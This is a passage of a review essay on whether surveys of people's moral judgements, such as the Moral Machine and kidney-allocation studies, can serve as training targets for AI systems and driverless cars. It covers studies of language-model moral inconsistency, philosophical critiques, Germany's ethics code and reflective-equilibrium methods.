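Other research suggests that chatbot training makes models worse at simulating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a dataset of roughly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments. Pretrained versions of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models predicted those responses better than versions that had further training. The data cover human behaviour in general, so the result may not hold for moral judgements.

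### Agreement on the case but not on the context

A model can match people's verdicts on a set of dilemmas and still respond differently from people when the circumstances change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, published in March 2026, tested this with 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, downloaded or accessed in November 2025.

The researchers started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a rule, such as a rule against killing or deceiving. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers checked them. One variation of the hostage case adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family.

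Each model answered every version 60 times, with the question phrased in three ways and the two options in both orders. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them chose to break it more often in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rule strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

The researchers then put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. People were more willing to break the rule when the victims were family or friends (by 12.2 points), when the dilemma included emotional details (10.5), and when it spelled out the benefits (8.3). For the models, the order was reversed on average, with spelling out the benefits having the largest effect and family ties the smallest.

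Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas also did not necessarily respond to context as people did. GPT-4o-mini matched the human majority, or the lack of one, in 65% of the 20 original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral 7B, did so in only 35%. Yet the sizes of OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the variation concerned benefits (0.52, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini) or emotions (0.61, compared with 0.50). With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 is not clearly distinguishable from chance, so the ranking of particular models is uncertain. The broader difference between people and models is better supported, though it too rests on a small survey.

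These shifts may be justified, because protecting family and preventing further crimes can be good reasons to break a rule. The study also had no control condition that added morally irrelevant details, so some of the shift could be a response to extra detail of any kind. The study does show that developers cannot assume a model has learned people's reasons just because it matches their survey answers to a fixed set of dilemmas.

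The researchers also found a pattern in the internal activity of a small Llama model that distinguished the original dilemmas from the variations. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made the model respond more or less to context, but lowered its scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers may therefore be able to correct some of what a model learned without collecting new judgements, but they would have to decide how much weight family ties deserve.

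### Newer tests of inaction

In *OMIT the Action* (October 2026), Lee, Song and colleagues revisited omission bias with 218 moral dilemmas because they thought Cheung and colleagues' 13 were too few. They wrote two versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to put it out of its misery, and the model has to say whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether to stop him. Doing nothing leaves the deer suffering in the first version and leads to its death in the second, so a model that recommends doing nothing both times is inconsistent about whether the deer should be killed.

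| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

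The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. In each family, the larger model had less omission bias. Since models in a family often share much of their training data, this suggests that the human data do not fully explain the bias, although Lee and colleagues caution that training may also have differed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but the most bias towards action, so a model with a low figure in the first column is not necessarily consistent.

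These rates are higher than they would be on typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only the dilemmas on which the five disagreed. On average, the eight models chose inaction both times in about 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with about 17% of a random sample from the full set. Five other frontier models also showed more omission bias on the selected dilemmas than on random ones. Most of the eight models were also well behind the leading systems of October 2026.

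Another weakness of the test is that "no" always meant doing nothing, so a model that tended to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found that tendency in chatbots, and these results cannot distinguish it from omission bias.

Instructions changed the results even though the training data stayed the same. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, but asking it to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again increased the bias. Some of the reduction came from models switching to action in both versions, which is just as inconsistent.

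### Repeated answers and answer labels

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, published in December 2025, reports the results of asking two OpenAI models for advice on the trolley problem 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. In most other cases, it avoided a clear answer. Two users who each received a clear answer would have received opposite advice about half the time. The other model, o1-mini, recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time.

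A language model can give different answers to the same dilemma because the people in its training text disagree with each other, even if none of them ever changes their mind. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. If 60% of the people in the training text always favour pulling the lever and 40% always oppose it, a model that has learned the text accurately may recommend pulling it 60% of the time.

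Some apparent moral preferences come from the format of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about how closely models' moral judgements match people's.

### Separating human data from training method

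To show that a model learned an inconsistency from its human data, researchers would first need to find the same inconsistency in the people who supplied the data. It should affect the same cases, shift answers in the same direction and be present before training. Even a close match could be a coincidence, so researchers would also need to change the data and see whether the model's answers changed.

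Researchers could test whether human ratings bias a model towards "no" by training two copies of one pretrained model in the same way. One copy would learn from all the ratings. The other would learn from the same set without the ratings that favoured "no" both when a question asked about leaving to help and when it asked about staying. If only the first copy became biased towards "no", the contradictory ratings would be the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the bias grew as the researchers put those ratings back.

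Researchers could then keep the ratings the same and change the training method. If a model became biased through reinforcement learning but not by imitating the answers that raters preferred, the method would be at least partly responsible. Both experiments could give positive results, as they would if training had enlarged a 55% preference to 88%. In each experiment, researchers would need to vary the answer labels and repeat each question to rule out effects of format and chance.

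Cheung and colleagues came closest with their three versions of Llama, but the versions differed in both data and method. Lee and colleagues did not test different stages of training, and the study of 22 models was limited to correlations with features such as size. Outside researchers could run the full experiment on OLMo 3, because its developers have published its training data and intermediate versions.

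## Whether people's choices show what a machine ought to do

Even if everyone gave the same answer to a dilemma every day and under every wording, and a model learned those answers perfectly, a car that followed the model could still do the wrong thing, because a whole population can agree on something wrong. If every respondent consistently preferred to save executives over homeless people, the data would record their opinion perfectly, but many of the Moral Machine's critics would still object to a car that acted on it.

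### What philosophers use dilemmas for

LaCroix argues that machine-learning researchers have misunderstood the purpose of dilemmas. Philosophers usually present them in pairs or series, changing one detail at a time until people's intuitions change, and then look for a principle that explains why. Foot's real subject was abortion, and the tram was useful to her because readers have fewer fixed opinions about trams. According to LaCroix, philosophers learn from such an exercise that if people's intuitions are roughly these, then this principle explains them, but they don't learn what the tram driver ought to do.

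LaCroix makes the same point about a puzzle from the theory of knowledge. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but don't seem to have knowledge. A simple case of this kind is a woman who reads the time from a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right. Most philosophers think she doesn't know the time, so they reject the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. LaCroix replies that their agreement is a fact about philosophers. If the whole profession had adopted that definition and stuck to it, the woman would count as knowing the time, and her case would not be a counterexample to the definition.

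LaCroix then argues that a dilemma is designed to be hard and to have no right answer. When people disagree about one, he thinks it is misguided to ask whose answer is false. It follows that a survey of dilemmas contains facts about what people said, but no moral facts for a model to learn. A researcher who treats those responses as correct answers is using opinion as a proxy for what is right, which LaCroix calls a category mistake.

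The mistake affects testing as well as training. Machine-learning researchers compare models on benchmarks, which pair a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, imagine a company that trains a car on Moral Machine answers, tests it against the same data and advertises its high score as proof that the car is more ethical than a competitor's. The score shows only that the car's choices match the respondents' answers.

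Such a score can even be lower for a better car. Suppose a test contains 100 crashes that differ only in the victims' social status, and in each one most respondents spared the higher-status person. A car that always spares the higher-status person scores 100%, while one that ignores status and chooses at random scores about 50%, even though most Moral Machine users asked for equal treatment when they had sliders. Researchers normally guard against misleading scores by testing a model on examples it has not seen, but that would not help here, because the answers to those examples would favour high status too.

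The claim that dilemmas have no right answer is too strong. Foot expected her readers to agree that the driver should steer towards the one man, and Thomson dismissed people's unease about the looped track as a mistake. Some of the Moral Machine's questions, such as whether to hit a person or a cat, are hardly dilemmas. LaCroix allows in a footnote that researchers could use dilemmas to check a machine if philosophers had established that maximising utility is the correct theory. The problem, then, is that nobody has established the right answers, which doesn't mean there are none. His conclusion still follows from this weaker premise, because a researcher who doesn't know the right answers can't confirm that a survey has recorded them.

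Philosophers who deny that there are objective moral facts could reply that public opinion is then the best target a machine can have. LaCroix agrees that survey data are the right tool for measuring what society will accept, but he objects when researchers measure acceptance and present it as ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a score for being ethical makes sense only if moral facts exist and we can discover them, and that researchers tend to assume both without argument. If moral claims only express emotions, as emotivists believe, even a perfect benchmark would measure only people's emotional attitudes. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer developers to talk about values instead of ethics, because anyone who hears that a car follows certain values will ask whose they are.

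A developer could largely meet this complaint by changing the label to "This car does what most of our respondents wanted," which may be honest. But it doesn't follow that the car *should* do what they wanted, and LaCroix and Luccioni call that inference a fallacy. To make the inference valid, the developer has to add a moral premise, for example that machines on public roads ought to follow the wishes of the majority. Somebody has to argue for that premise, because the survey can't supply it.

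### Public opinion and the law

In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) argues that nobody could defend that premise. He accuses *The Moral Machine Experiment* of reasoning in four steps: it finds out what the public prefers, presents the result to buyers and manufacturers as the best solution, treats the public's agreement as a moral licence, and concludes that engineers may program cars to kill people outside the vehicle to save those inside. He says the experiment fails at every step.

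Part of Harris's objection is legal and, as Paulo and colleagues report, relies on two English cases. In 1884, a court tried two shipwrecked sailors for murder because they had killed and eaten their cabin boy to stay alive, and it did not accept necessity as an excuse. The other case concerned conjoined twins in Manchester. Separating them would kill the weaker twin but could save her sister, and judges allowed surgeons to operate only after a long legal process. Harris considers it naive to think a website could settle in advance who may die without their consent.

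Paulo and colleagues reply that legislators can change the law, and that in a democracy public preferences may properly influence legislators, as long as the new law respects constitutional rights. A preference is not immoral just because it conflicts with current law, since the law may be what ought to change. They also find the law less uniform than Harris suggests. The twins judgment departed somewhat from the rule that necessity is no defence to murder, although Harris says in a note that the court confined its decision to that case. German lawyers discuss a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one. His act remains illegal, but he may go unpunished because the law can't require him to sacrifice himself.

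Their best point is that legislators are not in an emergency. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, whereas a parliament can write a rule for driverless cars years before a crash. Paulo and colleagues think this calls for new rules instead of old precedents. The contrast applies better to the sailors than to the twins, whose case the courts had time to examine. It also supports part of Harris's argument, because legislators who have time to write a rule carefully have less excuse for taking it straight from a website and bypassing the institutions that decide which preferences may become law.

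Harris also objects that the Moral Machine did not measure public morality. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, literature, argument and personal experience, and an instant click in something like a computer game does not reflect that process. He compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking "what people would prefer the answer to be". Paulo and colleagues answer that majorities can be wrong, but so can individuals, including moral philosophers. They argue that giving the majority's judgement no weight would lead to a "tyranny of the (moral) few". However, they accept that we must be able to dismiss a majority's wish to have cars kill members of some minority first, and doing so requires a standard that did not come from the survey.

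Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, an article for The Conversation, take a different view of how to involve the public. They argue that democracy requires people to debate and justify their choices to each other, and that a survey of clicks doesn't reveal anyone's reasons. They ask readers to imagine a human driver who defends her actions in a crash by pointing out that other people would have done the same, when most of us would want to hear a reason.

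### A choice about one crash and a rule for every crash

Respondents to the Moral Machine judge one crash at a time, but a manufacturer that adopts their answers applies them in every similar crash. Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", so we should ask instead what kind of world a rule would create if every car followed it.

Jaques considers what would happen if every car swerved to avoid children, even when that meant hitting an elderly person. In a supermarket car park, children could run about safely, but elderly people would almost certainly be run over and so would lose the freedom to go shopping. If cars instead swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, everybody would be safer walking in the road than on the pavement. A rule against sparing jaywalkers would impose the death penalty for a minor offence,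 which she thinks nobody deserves. She adds that in places like Manhattan, the traffic is so dense that people who never jaywalk may be unable to cross at all.

The car park example is exaggerated, because a rule for unavoidable crashes does nothing while the car can still brake, and a car in a car park usually can. But even if crashes are rare, a policy can do harm that no individual choice would reveal. Moral Machine users spared the young about three times in four. If 1,000 human drivers each had to choose between a child and an elderly person, and chose as those users did, about 250 of the elderly people would survive, whereas none would if 1,000 cars followed the majority's answer. The minority who would have spared the older person have no effect on the outcome, and the elderly bear all of a risk that used to fall partly on others.

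Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, give an example that also depends on the effects of a rule. A car that can't stop is heading for a vehicle whose passenger isn't wearing a seat belt, and it could swerve into one whose passenger is. A car programmed only to maximise survivors would hit the person with the seat belt, who is more likely to live. Furey and Hill think this is wrong, partly because it would discourage people from being careful. They therefore count recklessness as relevant, whereas Jaques thinks jaywalking should not count against someone. The two positions are compatible if cars should neither punish carefulness nor treat carelessness as a reason to kill. But a survey respondent's choice between the two victims would not show which principle they had in mind.

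Jaques is open to asking the public but objects to the question. She would like to create a game-like website about the patterns that different rules produce. Bigman and Gray came close to this when they asked people which of two kinds of car they would allow on the road. Jaques also thinks surveys should not limit people to the choices on the screen. Towns can add guardrails and better crossings so that fewer crashes become unavoidable, and cars could choose at random in those that remain.

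Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* "'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking". One can agree without a theory of moral truth, because a survey can leave out information that a policymaker needs. Lazar and Klein point out that real cars never choose between certain outcomes. Suppose a car must accept either a 10% chance of killing a child or a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If we multiply each probability by how bad the death would be, the car should put the child at risk unless the child's death is more than five times as bad. The Moral Machine showed that most people would spare the child, but not whether they think the child's death is slightly worse or ten times worse. Even perfectly consistent answers to its questions would not settle which risk the car should take. Better surveys might, since de Melo and colleagues have shown that people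 can respond to stated risks.

### Germany's ethics code

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) set out 20 official rules for driverless cars before the Moral Machine's results came out. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members also included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the national motorists' club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In August 2017, the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

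Some of the rules match what the Moral Machine's users wanted, and others directly conflict with it:

| Users tended to spare | German code |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Requires this where technically feasible |
| More people over fewer | Says that programming cars to reduce injuries in general "may be justifiable" |
| The young over the elderly | Prohibits this |
| Women over men | Prohibits this |
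| The fit over the large | Prohibits this |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Forbids those who create a risk to sacrifice people who do not |

The code bans "any distinction based on personal features", which would also rule out the users' preference for people of high status. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained the reason in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. He said that human dignity is inviolable, so a car may not choose between a child and an older person based on their ages.

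This argument rests on a principle, so counting people's choices can't refute it. Someone who rejects the ban on considering age would have to show that the principle is wrong, or that sparing the child is compatible with the older person's dignity. But the experts' authority doesn't prove the principle right. The philosopher David Miller, whom Paulo and colleagues quote, says we should test theories of justice partly against everyday beliefs about justice. A strong and stable preference for sparing children would be a reason to reconsider the ban.

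The public may not disagree with the ban. In the first two of Bigman and Gray's three studies, most people chose to treat young and old equally when given that option. The conflict between the German code and public opinion may therefore come partly from surveys that force people to choose between the two groups.

The code has its own difficulties. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Perhaps a manufacturer may choose a rule that lowers everyone's risk in advance, but not one that sacrifices identifiable people in a particular crash. An engineer would still struggle to apply that distinction to a car that must choose between one person and five. The commission admits that nobody can program decisions between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. It argues that courts can judge a human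 driver afterwards and excuse her because of the circumstances, whereas a program's decisions have to be made beforehand. Paulo and colleagues also emphasise that rules for cars are made in advance, but they see this as an opportunity to regulate. In 2024, they still described Germany's regulation of such dilemmas as ambiguous.

Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, does not think a poll should have overruled the commission. Paulo and colleagues quote him as saying that there is nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but that citizens should have had a chance to state their preferences, especially since the specialists disagreed.

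### Public acceptance and the lives at stake

Awad and colleagues similarly defend their experiment by arguing that policymakers should at least know public opinion, even if they need not follow it. If the public rejects self-driving cars, people will keep driving themselves, and people whom safer cars could have saved will die.

This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on the public being right. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and the morally best crash rule would save ten more people a year than the most popular one. If the best rule put buyers off and delayed the cars by a year, 1,000 more people would die, and the rule would take a century to make up the loss. A government might reasonably choose the popular rule even if it believed that rule was mistaken. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reasoned this way in 2016 when they warned that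 forcing cars to minimise casualties could delay adoption enough to cause more deaths than it prevented.

Furey and Hill reply that the Moral Machine helped to create this problem. In their view, the conflict between a moral car and a car people would buy arises only if morality requires cars to save the greatest number. The website's questions encourage that idea by leaving out cases that point the other way. Most people think, for example, that it is wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and that a parent may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers towards the parent's own four children. Furey and Hill conclude that a moral car needn't always save the larger number, so it needn't be a car that families refuse to buy.

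They also argue that the project draws attention to the wrong danger. Human error causes most accidents, so driverless cars would save many lives even if they made the wrong decision in every dilemma. If the public associates the cars with choosing victims, it may reject them, and people will die in accidents that the cars would have prevented.

Some of this is unconvincing. A parent has special duties to her own children, but a carmaker has no such tie to its customers, and a pedestrian could fairly ask why the company's wish to sell cars should increase her risk. Furey and Hill also offer little evidence that the website changed people's attitudes. They say that interest in the ethics of driverless cars rose sharply around the time the site opened in 2016, and that the site was the top search result on the subject. That shows the website was prominent, but to show that it made people more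 reluctant, researchers would have to compare its users' attitudes with those of similar people who had not used it.

Still, their argument shows that the case for measuring public acceptance assumes that acceptance exists before anyone asks about it. If the questions help to produce people's fears, a government that adjusts its rules to those fears is responding partly to the survey. Whose acceptance is at stake also matters, because buyers can refuse to buy a car, while pedestrians can only complain, vote or sue. LaCroix and Luccioni note that a manufacturer has a commercial reason to protect passengers even if protecting pedestrians would be right. Most people on the road might therefore reject a rule that maximised sales.

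### Whether anyone can do without intuitions

Defenders of survey data can also challenge the critics to name a better source. Philosophers test moral theories against judgements about cases, and most count it against a theory if it implies that a surgeon may cut up a healthy visitor for his organs. Jaques relies on such a judgement when she calls some of the Moral Machine's results repugnant, as do Furey and Hill when they say it would be wrong to swerve into the person wearing a seat belt. The principle of human dignity persuades people partly because they recoil from what it forbids. If all such judgements were worthless, nobody could set a target for a machine, whether by survey, committee or theory.

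Critics also can't easily claim that their own intuitions are more trustworthy than the public's. Paulo and colleagues point to research on professional philosophers that casts doubt on the idea of moral expertise, including Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on the order in which dilemmas are presented. Relying on a few specialists instead of millions of respondents might only replace one set of biases with another. The specialists would also be less representative, which would matter a great deal if moral truth depends on a community's beliefs and practices, as relativists think.

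The challenge succeeds against anyone who rejects all intuitions, but it doesn't show that a designer should use first reactions to forced choices about crashes. Testing a moral theory against the judgement that torturing someone for fun is wrong doesn't require a verdict on whether a car should hit a pensioner or a child. Lazar and Klein say that machines should follow "our best judgements, not necessarily our first ones", and a click on the Moral Machine often records a first judgement.

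Philosophers also use intuitions differently from the way a training algorithm does. When a theory conflicts with an intuition, a philosopher can reject the theory or decide that the intuition was a prejudice. Philosophers call this adjustment of principles and judgements to each other reflective equilibrium. During training, by contrast, the recorded answer counts as correct, and the algorithm changes the model whenever its output differs from that answer. The respondent may have answered out of prejudice, but nothing in the procedure allows a principle to overrule her. Miller's claim that everyday beliefs should test a theory "in part" supports giving those beliefs some weight, but not treating them as decisive.

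The Moral Machine's designers acted on this distinction when they left race out of their dilemmas. They evidently didn't think that a majority preference about race, however stable, should guide a car. Someone who agrees with them has already let a principle override a possible survey result, and then has to explain why age, sex or wealth should be treated differently. There may be a good explanation for age, because everyone who lives long enough is young once and old later, so a rule favouring the young could treat whole lives equally. But that is a moral argument, which people can examine and dispute, and counting survey responses can't replace it.

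### Three ways to use the answers

How much these objections matter depends on what someone does with the data. An engineer can build a model to reproduce people's answers, as Noothigattu and colleagues did. A transport ministry can weigh the answers alongside crash statistics, legal advice and moral argument when it writes a rule. Or it can decide on the rule without them and treat them as a warning of how the public may react.

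| Objection | Target | One input | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion is not moral fact (LaCroix) | Applies if the car's purpose is to do right | Applies if officials treat opinion as proof | Does not apply |
| Clicks bypass law and debate (Harris) | Applies | Applies little, since lawmakers can reject a preference | Does not apply |
| A rule is not a single choice (Jaques) | Applies | Applies unless the survey asks about rules | Applies in part |
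| The question's format shaped the answers | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The survey helped create the fear (Furey and Hill) | Applies in part | Applies in part | Applies |

Using people's answers as a target is the use most open to objection, because nobody reviews the answers before the car follows them. A developer who says openly that the car only follows public opinion can avoid LaCroix's objection, but not Jaques's. People who would spare a child in one imagined crash might be horrified by the pattern of deaths that results when every car does so.

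The line between a target and an input isn't always clear. The kidney algorithm by Freedman and colleagues uses survey answers only to break ties, but it then follows them automatically. The answers are one input to the whole system and the target for its tie-breaks. A useful test is whether anyone can reject the public's preference in a particular kind of case and give a reason. If the ministry can do this but never does, the survey is its target in practice.

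A ministry that uses the answers as a warning avoids most of the moral objections, since it doesn't claim that the public is right. But it does claim to know how people will react, and the Moral Machine's users never saw a real car follow their choices. Awad and colleagues may be right to expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. There might also be a backlash if a car killed an elderly woman and her family learned that the software had chosen her because of her age. Asking people whom they would spare can't show which backlash would be stronger. A ministry would learn more by describing both crashes, explaining the rule behind each and asking whether people would still allow the car on the road.

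## Using considered judgements instead of first reactions

A defender of survey data can accept most of these criticisms but attribute the problems to how the surveys are conducted. Respondents click quickly, know little about the case and seldom give a reason, so perhaps designers should collect judgements under better conditions instead of looking for a different source. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. A researcher who wanted his views on who should get a kidney would do better to ask him after he had slept and read the charts.

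### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) traces this idea to a procedure for ethics that John Rawls outlined in 1951. Rawls started from the considered judgements of competent judges, who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the human interests at stake and try hard to overcome their prejudices.

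Even a considered judgement can be wrong, so people also have to test their judgements against general principles. Suppose a man believes that a kidney should always go to the patient who would gain the most years of life. He considers a woman who has waited eight years and would gain 19 years, and a newcomer to the list who would gain 20. He feels sure the woman should get the kidney. He can decide that sympathy has misled him, or he can change his principle so that waiting time counts when the benefits are close. If he changes it, he has to check what the new principle implies for other patients, and he may have to revise it again. He reaches reflective equilibrium when his principles and his judgements about cases fit together and he sees no reason to change either. In the "wide" version, they must also fit relevant background theories, such as scientific ones.

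The method is meant to produce correct answers, at least in the sense of answers a person would accept on reflection. It might also make answers more repeatable, since someone who has worked out why waiting time matters has a reason to give the same answer next week. But people who start from different convictions will probably still disagree, and no designer can take a million survey respondents through the process.

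### The collective version

Savulescu and colleagues therefore adapt the method to public policy. They reject both the idea that cars should simply follow public opinion and Harris's view that the Moral Machine's results are useless.

In Savulescu and colleagues' version, researchers first check that the public's answers stay the same when the order and wording of the questions change, that respondents had enough time and information, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite survey data in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. They think survey answers that conflict so clearly with behaviour offer only a limited basis for policy. But behaviour may not deserve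 more trust, because people often have to make real decisions in distress.

Deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory it fits, and deliberators should dismiss one that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. Citizens' juries can discuss the question first. A smaller group, which may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, then works out a policy. Someone following Rawls's method might also revise the theories, but this group doesn't, because it needs a policy for one technology and not a complete account of ethics.

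Savulescu and colleagues check some of the Moral Machine's results against three theories. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. Kantians hold that human dignity rules out sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. All three reject sparing women over men. Utilitarians and contractualists would save the larger group, while a strict egalitarian would toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues agree with the public that the larger group should be saved, and cite a study of scarce intensive care in which 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one. Age is a harder case because utilitarians and contractualists have reason to favour the young, but participants in the same study tended to prefer a coin toss when one infant would live to 40 and the other to 41.

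Savulescu and colleagues could have screened the Moral Machine data more strictly. They consider the data robust, partly because respondents' age, politics and other characteristics barely affected the results and because pictures and text produced similar answers. Neither check could show whether forcing a choice affected the answers, since every respondent faced a forced choice.

### Screening out the preference for high status

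Savulescu and colleagues list the Moral Machine users' preference for sparing people of higher status. They do not work through this example, but either stage of their procedure would probably remove the preference.

A strict screening would remove it because it depends on the format of the question: most people chose equal treatment when they could.

Even if the preference had survived those checks, Kantians would reject it because an executive and a homeless person have the same dignity. Contractualists would probably reject it too, since someone who could turn out to be either person would want an equal chance. Utilitarians don't value status for its own sake, but they might spare a doctor because she will save others, or an executive because rich people tend to live longer. The deliberators would have to ask whether such benefits are large and certain enough to justify the rule. Since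 two of the theories oppose the preference and the third supports it only conditionally, they would most likely tell engineers to give the executive and the homeless person the same weight.

Checking preferences against moral theories makes the training target more likely to be correct, because a preference that fails the check is rejected however many people hold it and however consistently they express it. But the verdict depends on which theories the deliberators consult. A group that consulted a tradition of special respect for elders might reach a different conclusion about age. Savulescu and colleagues favour theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which gives philosophers considerable power over the result. They also admit that they have no method for resolving cases in which some theories support a widespread intuition and others reject it,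 which are the cases where a transport ministry would most want help.

The procedure keeps more information than a vote. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, using the question of whether people's responsibility for their own health should affect their access to scarce care. They argue that referendums often produce coarse results that leave out the reasoning behind people's preferences. The method is still under development. According to the National University of Singapore's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics*, the university is funding Savulescu's work on the method with S$2 million until the end of October 2026.

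### Predicting what people would judge under better conditions

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg go further than filtering the answers people have given. They want to predict the answers people would give if they were informed, rational and impartial. They model this approach on US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They say that a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar confirmed Marshall's claim.

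One proposal is to train a model on people's choices between kidney patients and then correct its predictions for common errors. The table shows how researchers could detect and correct each error.

| Error | How to detect it | How to correct it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give groups different amounts of information | Predict the answer people would give with the most information | Somebody has to choose the information |
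| Confusion | Compare patients on three, six or nine features | Predict the answer people would give if the case were simpler | The extra features may have given people a good reason to answer differently |
| Bias | Ask which features should not count, such as race | Hide those features, then check whether otherwise similar patients fare equally | Other features, such as postcodes, can reveal the hidden ones |
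| Order and wording | Show different groups different versions | Predict the answer of people who have seen both versions | People who see both may still be mistaken |

A designer could correct for ignorance by estimating how much the missing information changes people's choices. Suppose 60% of respondents give a kidney to a light drinker over a heavy drinker, but only 45% do in another group, which is told that the heavy drinker's kidney disease is genetic. In a Bradley–Terry model, the light drinker's lead falls from about 0.41 to −0.20, a drop of 0.61. The designer could subtract 0.61 from the light drinker's lead for each person who wasn't told. The predicted choice would switch to the heavy drinker for someone whose original lead was 0.5, but not for someone whose lead was 2. This assumes that the information would move everyone by the same amount, which is unlikely, because some people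 object to heavy drinking whatever caused the disease. The designer could test the prediction by giving the information to some of the people who weren't told and asking them again. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tested all of their suggestions.

The corrections would improve invariance most directly, because the model would predict one answer for all versions of a question. They would also bring the target closer to what people would accept on reflection. However, the model's repeatability is not evidence that the person it represents has made up her mind, because it can return the same prediction every time even if she still wavers.

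### Who decides what counts as an error

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want people to set the standard themselves. If a respondent changes her answer after learning a fact, and agrees that the fact is relevant, then the informed answer is better by her own standard. The vast majority of participants in their preliminary surveys said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Someone who says this but favours richer patients is making a mistake she would recognise. That gives researchers another reason to discard the preference for high status, one that doesn't depend on a panel of philosophers.

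Using considered judgements works less well when people's standards differ. Participants disagreed about whether dependants or a history of violent crime should count. If a respondent sincerely believes that wealth should count, her answers contain no error by her own standards. A hospital that removed wealth from its model would impose the majority's standard on her. The hospital may be right to do so, but it would need a moral argument, as a government does when it overrides a popular preference.

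One way to avoid imposing a standard is to give each person a separate adviser. *The artificial moral advisor*, by Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), describes an AI system that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but would take account of its user's principles and values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a similar use in mind for their model. The surgeon would still decide at 3 a.m., but if the model's answer differed from his, he would have a reason to reconsider or to consult a colleague. Personal advisers don't help with a self-driving car, because the rule it follows affects everyone on the road.

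### Asking people for their reasons

All of these proposals assume that researchers can find out how people reach their judgements. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* explores this through interviews with 20 Americans in 2024. The participants imagined advising a hospital committee on its rules for allocating kidneys. They said which features of a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why. For the first pair, the researchers picked two features that the participant considered relevant and set them against each other. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that many people changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

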